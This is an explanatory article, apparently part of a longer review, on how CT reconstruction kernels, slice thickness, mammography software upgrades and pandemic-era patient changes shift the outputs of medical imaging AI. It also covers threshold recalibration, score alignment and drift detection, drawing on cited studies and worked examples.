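As X-rays cross the chest, tissue absorbs or scatters some of them. If N₀ photons set out along a line and N reach the detector, then ln(N₀/N) is the total attenuation along that line. The scanner measures such totals from hundreds of angles, and the full set is called a sinogram. Reconstruction software works back from the totals to the attenuation μ at each point, and then converts it to Hounsfield units (HU):

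HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) ÷ μ of water

The Hounsfield scale, used for CT density, sets water at 0 and air at about −1000. Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, used a chest phantom, a life-size model of a torso, with lung tissue at about −900, solid nodules at 100 and hazy "ground-glass" nodules at −630.

Back-projection is the simplest way to turn the totals into an image. It spreads each total evenly along its line and adds up the contributions from all angles. A small nodule appears bright because many lines cross there, but the lines also leave a haze around it. Filtered back-projection first processes each projection so that a spike has negative values on either side, which cancel the haze when the projections overlap.

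The reconstruction kernel is a filter, and operators can choose from many. A sharp kernel preserves or exaggerates fine detail, so edges look crisp, but it also amplifies noise and can make the rim of a dense object too bright. A soft kernel gives a smoother image with blurrier edges. On many Siemens scanners a higher number means a sharper kernel, so B30f is soft and B80f is sharp, but manufacturers have no common scale. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of AI in lung screening, identifies smooth kernels with a list of dozens of names, including a GE kernel called "Detail".

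### Newer reconstruction methods and detectors

Filtered back-projection treats every measurement as equally reliable. When the dose is low, few photons get through the shoulders or a large patient, and the filter turns the resulting noise into grain and streaks. Iterative reconstruction reduces this by working in repeated steps. In its most complete form, model-based reconstruction, the software starts with an estimated image, calculates what the detector would have recorded from it, compares that with the real measurements and adjusts the image to minimise:

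Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − predictedᵢ)² + β × R(image)

The weight wᵢ is small for noisy measurements. R penalizes implausibly rough images, and the strength setting, β, determines how much that penalty counts. If β is too high, the software smooths away small lesions along with the noise. Hybrid iterative methods use a simpler noise model and skip the full simulation of the scanner.

Deep-learning reconstruction replaces the hand-written penalty with patterns that a neural network has learned, usually from pairs of low-dose and standard-dose images. In the review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) cites dose reductions of roughly 43% to 81% in selected studies, but warns that strong settings or very low doses can suppress subtle lesions or create structures that aren't there. Its speed has also helped adoption of deep-learning reconstruction. On Tsuchiya and colleagues'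 Canon scanner, filtered back-projection took 15 seconds at the highest dose, deep-learning reconstruction 45 seconds and model-based reconstruction nearly four minutes.

Hospitals have adopted iterative reconstruction at different rates. *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes iterative methods as the common choice in clinical practice, while *Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?* (2023) notes that many sites still used filtered back-projection for lung screening.

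Photon-counting detectors change the raw measurements. A conventional detector converts X-rays to light and then to an electrical signal, while a photon-counting detector registers individual photons and sorts them by energy. This reduces electronic noise and can improve resolution. Researchers are still comparing the two types on phantoms. In *Evaluation of a CZT-based photon-counting detector CT prototype*, for example, Mei, Roshkovan and colleagues (2026) scanned six 3D-printed lungs copied from patients' CT images.

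Two of the detectors discussed below were trained on LUNA16, a set of 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public lung CT collection described in 2011. These scans predate the commercial use of deep-learning reconstruction and photon-counting scanners.

### One detector and two kernels

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, tested a RetinaNet trained on LUNA16, which draws a box around each suspected nodule and gives it a confidence score. The study kept the network's weights fixed and ran it on pairs of images from the National Lung Screening Trial. Each pair came from one raw scan, reconstructed once with the soft B30f kernel and once with the sharp B80f kernel.

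The detector found 155 nodules on both versions. The average absolute change in their measured diameter was 0.27 millimetres, about a third of the width of a typical CT pixel. Even a change this small can affect follow-up, which depends on nodule size. For a single solid nodule, guidelines from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, generally advise no routine follow-up below 6 millimetres, another CT in 6 to 12 months between 6 and 8, and an earlier scan or further tests above 8. Eight of the 155 nodules (5.2%) crossed one of these cut-offs when only the kernel changed.

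Soliman analysed a larger sample of 367 nodules from 110 patients to see which sizes were most likely to change category. A change counted only if the diameter differed by more than 0.41 millimetres, the estimated variation between repeat measurements. Among nodules of 6 to 10 millimetres, 12% changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), compared with 5.9% of those of 3 to 6 millimetres and none above 10. Changes occurred in both directions, so some patients would get an unnecessary scan and others would miss one.

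Detection confidence did not change significantly (p = 0.22), so a hospital that monitored only confidence would not have noticed the altered recommendations. But the sample included only nodules that the detector found on both images, so it excluded any that the detector found with only one kernel.

Soliman also examined the detector's embeddings of 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. Going from a soft to a sharp kernel moved the embeddings in nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. A classifier trained on three manufacturers distinguished soft from sharp kernels on the fourth with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. If this holds for other models, a hospital could recognise a kernel change on an unfamiliar brand of scanner without collecting new examples.

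Soliman's single-author preprint covers one detector, and most of the nodules were solid. Soliman expects detection of hazier, subsolid nodules to be more sensitive to reconstruction settings.

### What the file header can reveal

A CT file's header has fields for the manufacturer, slice thickness, kernel and other details. A hospital could monitor these fields instead of the images. This would probably have worked for the B30f and B80f pairs, because the kernels have different names.

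In a separate test on scans of a phantom, the header's kernel field did not distinguish filtered back-projection from ASIR, GE's hybrid iterative method, at strengths of 30%, 50% and 70%. The field was "STANDARD" for all four versions because it names the filter, not the amount of iterative processing applied afterwards.

Soliman then calculated four statistics from small patches of the image: noise, edge steepness, the balance of fine to coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Iterative processing lowers the noise and makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so these statistics change even when the kernel field does not. The four statistics separated filtered back-projection from ASIR with an AUROC of 0.91 at 30% strength, 0.98 at 50% and 0.99 at 70%, while the kernel field was no better than chance. On the real pairs of soft and sharp scans, the statistics reached an AUROC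 of about 0.95.

However, the paper reports no nodule results for the phantom, so it does not show that the change missing from the header also altered the detector's measurements. It compared the statistics with only one header field. Qurashi notes that deep-learning images usually have their own series descriptions and algorithm labels, although manufacturers fill in these fields inconsistently.

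Monitoring scan metadata can catch some changes, such as thicker slices, but miss others, such as a new strength setting recorded under the same kernel name. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports and uses image headers for context. A programme like this might detect falling agreement, but staff might wrongly attribute it to the patients if the headers don't show the new setting. Pixel statistics can also mislead, because larger patients produce noisier images, so a hospital would need to check whether its patients had changed before attributing a difference to the scanner.

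### Noise and slice thickness

Soliman simulated added noise on about 180 LIDC-IDRI scans. The noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 millimetres, but outright misses remained rare and measured diameters barely changed. A simulated kernel change altered the diameters but barely affected confidence. However, the simulated kernel changed diameters by about 1 millimetre, almost four times as much as the real one, and changed fine texture only about an eighth as much. The noise results are therefore better evidence of which measurement is vulnerable than of how much it would change in a clinic.

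A pilot with the same detector in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) suggests that moderate noise has little effect on detection. On 21 scans, the detector found 57 of 126 nodules in the original images, 53 with noise simulating half the dose and 52 with noise simulating a quarter. When the slices were 5 millimetres thick, it found only 33. Because LUNA16 comes from LIDC-IDRI, the detector may have trained on some of these scans, so they are a weak test of how it would perform on new patients.

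At very low doses, image noise can make a detector miss nodules. Tsuchiya and colleagues tested a commercial Fujifilm detector on their phantom. At the highest dose, it found 84.5% of the nodules within its intended size range with either filtered back-projection or deep-learning reconstruction. At about one-seventieth of that dose, it found none with filtered back-projection and 75% with deep-learning reconstruction. The software identifies the lungs before searching inside them, and heavy noise could make that first step fail. Two radiologists, who knew where the nodules were, could still see 62.5% of them on the low-dose filtered back-projection images.

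Thick slices cause a different problem because each pixel averages the tissue through the slice's full thickness. Suppose a solid nodule 4 millimetres across, at 100 HU, sits in lung at −900 HU. If it lies entirely inside one 5-millimetre slice, a pixel at its centre is four-fifths nodule and one-fifth lung, which averages to −100 HU. If it straddles two slices equally, that pixel is −500 HU in both, a value typical of a ground-glass nodule.

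Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, looked for this effect in 154 scans, again with the RetinaNet detector. Sensitivity was 84.8% with slices 1 millimetre apart, 82.4% at 3 millimetres and 71.6% at 5. At 5 millimetres, it ranged from 61.9% to 79.5% depending on where nodules fell relative to the slices. But at 1 millimetre, where position should hardly matter, the range was even wider, from 78.5% to 98.5%, so much of the variation could be chance. Sensitivity depended more clearly on the ratio of slice spacing to nodule size. The detector found 92.4% of nodules more than twice as wide as the spacing, and 61.4% of those no wider than the spacing.

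### Tests of other nodule software

The best independent test of kernels is a study of 300 people in a screening programme in Tianjin, China. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran AVIEW, a commercial system whose detection component was trained on LUNA16, on several reconstructions of each person's scan. They compared its results with the consensus of two radiologists, who found that 111 people had a nodule that would determine their follow-up.

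As in Soliman's experiment, the kernel had no clear effect on detection. AVIEW found 87.4% of these nodules with a medium-soft kernel and 82.0% with the sharp B80f, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Unlike Soliman's sample, this one included nodules that the system missed on either version.

The system's decision about each scan changed far more. It correctly flagged 77.5% of the 111 people as having a nodule that needed attention with the medium-soft kernel, but only 31.5% with the sharp kernel. The system classifies each nodule as solid, part-solid, nonsolid or calcified, and excludes calcified nodules because calcium often indicates an old, healed infection. Among the nodules that both the radiologists and the system picked as a scan's most important, the system called 46 of 62 calcified on the sharp images when the radiologists called them solid, and none on the medium-soft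 images. This is probably because sharpening pushed some pixels towards the brightness of calcium. Of the 76 people the system missed on the sharp images, 58 had a nodule that it found but misclassified as calcified.

The radiologists had judged nodule type on images with the same medium-soft kernel, which may have favoured that setting but could not plausibly account for a drop of 46 percentage points. Changing the slice thickness from 1 to 2 millimetres had no significant effect, in line with Soliman's finding that losses are small until slices become thick. Mao and colleagues advise against running the AI on sharp-kernel images and recommend giving it images made with the kernel that radiologists use.

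Reconstruction settings can also affect measured nodule size. In *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, Guedes Pinto, Penha and colleagues (2023) found that 10 of 13 studies reported a significant effect of kernel on measured volume. In a phantom study, *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality*, volume errors were larger with a lung kernel than with a soft-tissue kernel at every dose, and deep-learning reconstruction reduced them. The evidence on reconstruction algorithms is less consistent. *Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?* cites an earlier phantom study in which filtered back-projection and iterative reconstruction gave nearly identical volumes, although the software in that earlier study predated modern AI.

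Reconstruction settings can also affect models that predict cancer risk. Sybil, a public model, estimates a person's lung cancer risk over up to six years from one CT scan. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (2025) describes Sybil's scores as sensitive to slice thickness and reconstruction kernel.

### Scanner shift in MRI, X-ray and CT

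CT looks much less vulnerable to data drift in broad comparisons. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers, then tested them on images from the same source and from another. They used seven public datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows how much AUROC changed when the test images came from a different source.

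| Scan type | Datasets | Comparisons | Average change in AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Breast, prostate | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 to +0.005 |
| X-ray | Chest | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 to −0.018 |
| CT | Kidney, lung, two of head and neck | 7 | −0.02 | −0.056 to +0.013 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that performance fell least on CT because CT acquisition is more standardised, while MRI contrast depends on many adjustable settings. This fits the brain MRI evidence, but the ranking is based on few comparisons. One prostate MRI network, trained on Siemens scans, fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about chance level, on other manufacturers' scans. Without that network, the average MRI drop would be 0.034, less than the 0.056 drop for kidney CT. The X-ray figure comes from one Brazilian hospital.

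The study also compares manufacturers rather than the same scanner over time, and uses different patients for each. It therefore cannot isolate the effect of a kernel or a software update, as comparing two reconstructions of one raw scan can.

Results for head CT are more mixed. *Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance* (Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2019 competition in which four teams' models read 1,177 head scans from five institutions. Scanner manufacturer was associated with accuracy in detecting bleeding and acute stroke, but not in detecting mass effect (displacement of brain tissue by swelling or a growth) or in judging whether a scan was normal for the patient's age. Thinner slices were associated with better detection of bleeding and mass effect, but the choice of model mattered most.

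Manufacturer and institution overlapped so closely that Zhu and colleagues had to leave institution out of the analysis. The apparent manufacturer effect could therefore partly reflect differences in the hospitals' patients or protocols.

### Small changes near a cut-off

The small average drop in AUROC for CT is compatible with the changed follow-up categories. AUROC measures only ranking, and a tiny change in score or size rarely moves a clearly benign nodule above a clearly malignant one. In their lung CT test, Guo and colleagues kept only nodules that radiologists had given the lowest or highest malignancy rating. This made the labels more reliable but left out the uncertain cases, where a small change is most likely to matter. Even so, AUROC fell by 0.032 and 0.048 in the two lung comparisons, more than the CT average.

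A follow-up rule turns a continuous measurement into a few categories. Suppose 400 patients each have one nodule, with diameters spread evenly between 6 and 10 millimetres, or 100 per millimetre. A new kernel makes half of the nodules measure 0.27 millimetres larger and half 0.27 millimetres smaller. The average diameter stays the same, but about 13 or 14 nodules rise above the 8-millimetre cut-off, a similar number fall below it, and a similar number fall below 6 millimetres. About 40 patients, or 10%, would get a different recommendation.

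This is close to the 12% that Soliman found, although the real changes varied in size and the count excluded the smallest ones. The proportion depends on how many nodules lie near a cut-off, so changing kernels could have little effect at a clinic that sees mostly large tumours but would matter in a screening programme.

Mao and colleagues' results show that a change in a nodule's labelled type can do more harm than a change in its measured size. A nodule that measures slightly smaller may still get a follow-up scan, but one labelled calcified is excluded from the assessment whatever its size.

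Hospitals can test for both problems before they change a setting by reconstructing the same recent scans with the old and new settings and counting the patients whose recommendation changes. Unlike testing an MRI upgrade, this requires no volunteers or second scans, but the hospital has to do it while it still has the raw measurements, which many scanners delete automatically to free up space.

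## Mammography software changes and a fixed decision threshold

An AI tool for mammography usually flags an exam when its score exceeds a cut-off called the decision threshold. In breast screening, a flag can lead directly to a recall, in which the woman is invited back for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women who attend, so a tool's recall rate depends almost entirely on how it scores healthy women.

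### The same ranking with more than twice the recalls

Suppose healthy women's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.75. The tool flags 4.0% of them. The manufacturer of the X-ray machine then updates its software, and every score rises by 0.5. The tool now flags every healthy woman who would previously have scored above 1.25, which is 10.6% of them. The AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of eight patients, because the scores of women with cancer have also risen by 0.5.

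Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and the scores of those 80 are also normally distributed, with an average of 3. The AUROC is 0.98 in every row of the table.

| | Healthy women flagged (of 9,920) | Women with cancer flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 397 | 72 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 1,048 | 77 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 121 | 62 |

After the upward shift, the service would recall about 650 more healthy women to find five more cancers, and staff would soon notice the crowded clinics. The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Recalls would fall by about 60%, but the service would miss ten more cancers, which would be found only when the women developed symptoms or attended their next screening, three years later in the UK.

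Moving the threshold to 2.25 would exactly undo the first shift, and moving it to 1.25 would undo the second. Detecting and measuring the shifts is harder. The same is true of any tool that compares a score with a threshold, including one built on a mammography foundation model.

### Image processing in mammography

A mammography machine produces two versions of each image. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, explain that the machine first corrects the detector's raw output for faults. Software then compresses the wide range of pixel values into one that suits the human eye, adjusting contrast and often sharpening the image or reducing noise. Each manufacturer has its own software, several versions and settings are in use at once, and some manufacturers will adjust the result to suit a clinic's preferences.

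AI companies mostly design their tools for processed mammograms, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw images, according to Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. The tools therefore depend on image processing that manufacturers designed for radiologists and can change without consulting the AI company.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software in use. One screening unit had processing settings that appeared nowhere else in the audit. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard radiation dose. In records of 26 Hologic machines going back to 2011, the team found two to six software versions in use at the same time. A threshold that suits one machine may therefore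 not suit another of the same model.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

The best-documented case of an upgrade changing an AI tool's recall rate comes from NHS Grampian, the health service for north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial tool made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations taken on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines from April 2016 to March 2019. Kheiron produced the scores without seeing the women's outcomes, and university analysts calculated the results in a secure system that the company could not access. Nobody used the scores in the women's care.

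Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had preset the recall threshold at 0.1117. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at that threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, but not on the one used here.

The researchers gave the company a validation set of 16,204 examinations, from which it calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. With this threshold, the recall rate still jumped partway through the period, on a different date for each of four machines. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

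| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the women attending or in the season would have affected all the machines at once. Mia stayed the same throughout. The evidence on ranking is less direct because the AUROC of 0.95 pools images from both software versions.

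Human readers coped with the upgrade, but new equipment can affect them too. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* describes a much larger change in New South Wales, Australia, where the overall recall rate hardly moved, from 5.9% to 6.0%, but the rate for women attending for the first time rose from 10.2% to 13.0%.

In Grampian, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set them. Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, compared with 48.3% for the same women at the preset threshold. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 21 fewer than at the preset threshold, but it also recalled about 16,000 fewer women. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of the women and caught 261 of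 the cancers. The new thresholds therefore made the tool usable alongside human readers, but its recall rate was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts from two readers together.

Labels arrive slowly, which also made the second threshold difficult to set. The images from the upgraded machines included so few cancers that the researchers had to give the company 35 more to make the estimate stable.

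### Recall rates in live screening

The same problem has since appeared in studies at working clinics. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography tool at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had set the tool's starting thresholds using images from around 2016.

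After about two weeks, the tool's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers had recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a stand-in and raised the thresholds. Over the following weeks, the tool recalled 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, while human readers recalled 4.7% at both. The aim was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, which only the first service achieved.

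The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older images. This is close to the pattern in the worked example, though it is based on 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues attribute only part of the shift to equipment, since human readers had also become more selective over the eight years and the mix of cases had changed.

Results on the older images suggest that the machines are one cause. The tool recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Different women were examined on each machine, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the equipment, but the Selenia Dimensions is also the machine on which Mia recalled nearly half the women in Grampian.

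In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of Mia in the care of 10,889 women in Grampian in 2023. To prevent drift, the service paused all changes to the mammography machines' hardware and software during the study, but the machines had already moved to software version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibration, but there was no time and approvals were hard to get, so the team used thresholds derived from the 2016 to 2019 images.

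Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the intervening mammography software change explains the difference. Mia was also a new version, which alone can shift scores, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found for a different product.

The way the service used the tool limited the harm that a shift could do. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and senior readers then reviewed the mammograms of the 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but the first two readers had not. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. Most of these extra reviews took less than 30 seconds. If the scores had drifted upwards, the senior readers would have had more mammograms to review but would have recalled few of the extra women.

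Scores can also fall. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish screening images from 2008 to 2019. When they set the threshold on images from Philips machines and applied it to images from GE machines, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Setting it on GE images and applying it to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%. A service that replaced one make with the other and kept its threshold would risk similar errors, although the study did not follow such a replacement.

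### Exposure and compression

Images also vary within a single software version, because staff and machines adjust the settings for each woman. William Lotter's group at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston studied seven factors in how mammograms are taken, including machine version, X-ray exposure and how firmly the machine compresses the breast. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 mammograms from one American health system, taken between 2010 and 2019. The group tested the 11 best models from an international competition and an ensemble that combined them.

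The settings were associated with the accuracy of both AI and radiologists, but not always in the same way. Each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 4.5% drop in the ensemble's specificity, but no significant change in the radiologists'. Firmer compression was associated with a 1.3% drop in the radiologists' specificity and no significant change for the AI. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that a higher X-ray tube voltage slightly raised specificity for both.

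Thicker breasts need longer exposures, as Goldring and colleagues note, so the women with high exposures had different breasts from those with low ones. The group adjusted for several clinical factors, but this may not have removed the difference completely, so the results don't show that a clinic could improve the AI's results by lowering the exposure. The finding about radiologists is still useful because it means that steady human recall rates don't guarantee steady AI recall rates.

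### Aligning new scores with old ones

Resetting a threshold in the usual way requires many examinations with known outcomes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the London study, reports that the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre. After an upgrade, a service would have to wait for that many women to attend and then for their results.

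Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a way to avoid the wait. Their team, from Kheiron and Imperial College London among others, calls the method unsupervised prediction alignment. It uses only the tool's scores and needs no diagnoses. It has three steps:

1. Collect the scores from a reference set of images, usually the one the developers used to choose the threshold, and a smaller set of scores from the new machine or software. For each set, work out what share of the scores falls below any given value.
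2. Match the two sets by rank, so that the median new score corresponds to the median old score, the 96th percentile to the 96th percentile, and so on, drawing straight lines between the matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine to its old equivalent, and apply the original threshold.

If F is the share of scores below a value, the conversion is:

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(new score))

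In the worked example, the 96th percentile of healthy women's scores was 1.75 before the update and 2.25 after it. The method converts 2.25 to 1.75, so the tool again flags 4.0% of healthy women. Unlike subtracting 0.5 from every score, the method also works if the update moves high scores more than low ones. It never changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC on that machine stays the same.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on 12,285 British cases. They chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on Hologic images, then applied the classifier to images from three other manufacturers. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

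| Machine | Country | Women | Youden's index before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index improved greatly for the Giotto machine but not for the other two, where the shift had moved sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions by about the same amount. Alignment largely restored the intended balance between them, which matters to a clinic even though the index does not measure it. It did the same for a classifier of cancer in microscope slides from two hospitals that used different stains. On mammograms from a new scanner, alignment also reduced the calibration error, the gap between the scores and the real frequency of cancer, from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original images.

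Those comparisons are between sites, so to imitate change over time, the team simulated a clinic that examined 250 women a week while it replaced its scanner, added a second one, or received a software update that sharpened the images. Sensitivity and specificity became unbalanced without alignment, but stayed balanced or soon recovered when the team refitted the alignment each week for each scanner on the previous two weeks' scores. The sharpening was an artificial change to Hologic images, so it did not test a real upgrade like Grampian's.

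The simulated clinic would still have had a gap after a sudden update, because the method relies entirely on scores from before the update in the first week and on a mixture of old and new scores in the second. A service that knew the date of the update could discard the old scores, but it would then have to wait for enough new ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that 250 women were enough to restore the balance, and that 500 gave nearly the best results. Screening services may need more, because they recall only about 5% of women, so only about 12 in a sample of 250 would score above the threshold. By the usual formula for sampling error, a recall rate meant to be 5% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 250 women and 0.7 with 1,000. Each Grampian machine examined about 310 women a month on average, so one machine would take about three months to reach 1,000,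 though machines with the same software might share a correction.

### When the patients change as well

Alignment treats any difference between the old and new scores as an effect of the equipment. If cancer becomes more common, the scores should rise, but alignment removes part of that rise.

In a clinic for women with symptoms, 100 of every 1,000 might have cancer. With the score distributions from the first example and a threshold of 1.75, the tool would flag 125 women, 89 of whom have cancer. If the number with cancer doubled to 200 and the equipment stayed the same, the tool would flag 211 women without alignment and find 179 of the cancers. Alignment makes the new scores match the old distribution, so the tool would flag 125 women again, as if the threshold had been raised from 1.75 to about 2.71. It would find only 123 cancers, 56 fewer than without alignment, and its sensitivity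 would fall from 89% to 61%.

In screening, the loss is much smaller because cancer is rare. If the number of women with cancer rose from 100 to 200 in every 10,000, the tool would find about 175 of them with alignment and 179 without it. But with alignment, the recall rate would stay at 4.9% instead of rising to 5.7%, so a service that monitored recall rates would not detect the change.

Smaller rises do happen. In Grampian, routine reading found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the earlier study and 9.7 in 2023. De Vries and colleagues mention ordinary variation and screening delays during the pandemic as possible reasons. With the same score distributions, a rise of that size would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the recall rate, so alignment would do little harm.

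A change in the women's ages or breast density could matter more, because it affects the scores of the healthy majority. Schurz and colleagues excluded the small group of women with the densest breasts from the data used to set the thresholds. The AUROC did not change significantly, but the three systems produced 27% to 35% more false positives when applied to the full population. If a service put its new scanner in a district with younger women, who tend to have denser breasts, alignment would correct for the effect of their age as if the scanner had caused it.

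Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the new rate of cancer is known, they advise resampling the reference set to match it. If the cause of a shift is unclear, they advise against correcting automatically and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can check for other causes. Screening programmes already record women's ages, so a change in age is easy to check.

### When the ranking changes too

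Alignment also assumes that the tool still separates cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report a case where this is doubtful in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran a commercial tool, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The best single threshold was 23, on a scale that runs up to 100. At that threshold, the tool flagged 23.5% of women examined on Siemens machines and 5.0% of those examined on Philips machines. It caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens images but only 65.7% on the Philips ones.

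Using separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly increased the number of cancers found. On the Philips images, sensitivity rose to 77.1%, still well below the radiologists' 94.3%. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on few images from this type of machine.

The Philips group had only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to make results look better than they are. Even so, no threshold recovered the radiologists' performance on the Philips images. Alignment could not have done so either, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Blum and colleagues advise programmes to consider not using an AI tool on a machine where it performs this badly.

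## COVID-19 in chest X-rays and the detection of drift

In early 2020, hospitals kept using most of the same X-ray machines, but within weeks they were seeing different patients, many with a disease that no existing model had been trained on. This was almost the reverse of NHS Grampian's mammography software upgrade, which changed the images while the women attending stayed much the same. Because the change caused by COVID-19 was sudden and its date is known, researchers have used it to study how a fixed model copes and whether software can detect such a change without waiting for diagnoses.

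### What changed in 2020

Kore and colleagues describe two changes at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga, Ontario. Hazy or solid patches in both lungs, previously uncommon on its chest X-rays, became much more common from March 2020. Public health rules also meant that fewer people came in with other illnesses.

Whether the new disease counts as prevalence shift or concept drift depends on the label. For a model that reports "lung opacity", it is prevalence shift, because the label is still correct for a hazy patch caused by COVID-19 and such patches are just more common. For a model that reports "bacterial pneumonia", it is concept drift, because a similar patch may now have a different cause. The relation between image and answer also kept changing. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that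 predicts a COVID-19 patient's risk of death. If it was trained on data from before vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had been vaccinated.

The pandemic changed which patients had chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital and how staff used the existing machines. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* that portable machines took 28% of the hospital's chest X-rays in the last three months of 2019 and 51% over the next 18 months. The share of inpatients rose from 14% to 28%. More of the X-rays were also anteroposterior (AP), with the beam entering through the chest and leaving through the back. This puts the heart farther from the detector than in the usual posteroanterior (PA) view, so it looks larger.

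### Comparing two windows of images

A drift detector needs no diagnoses. Most of them work in four steps:

1. Choose a reference window of images, usually from a period when somebody had checked the model's accuracy, and a current window, such as the last 30 days.
2. Turn every image into a short list of numbers, either an embedding from a pretrained network or the diagnostic model's own outputs.
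3. Measure the gap between the two sets of lists.
4. Work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, and raise an alarm if the real one is larger.

Comparing windows of images can reveal changes that no single image would. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give the example of a product developed on images from many settings and then used mostly in hospitals with poorer image quality. Each image might resemble something in the training data even though the overall mix is quite different.

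A common measure for the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If x and x′ are embeddings from the reference window, and y and y′ are embeddings from the current one, then:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

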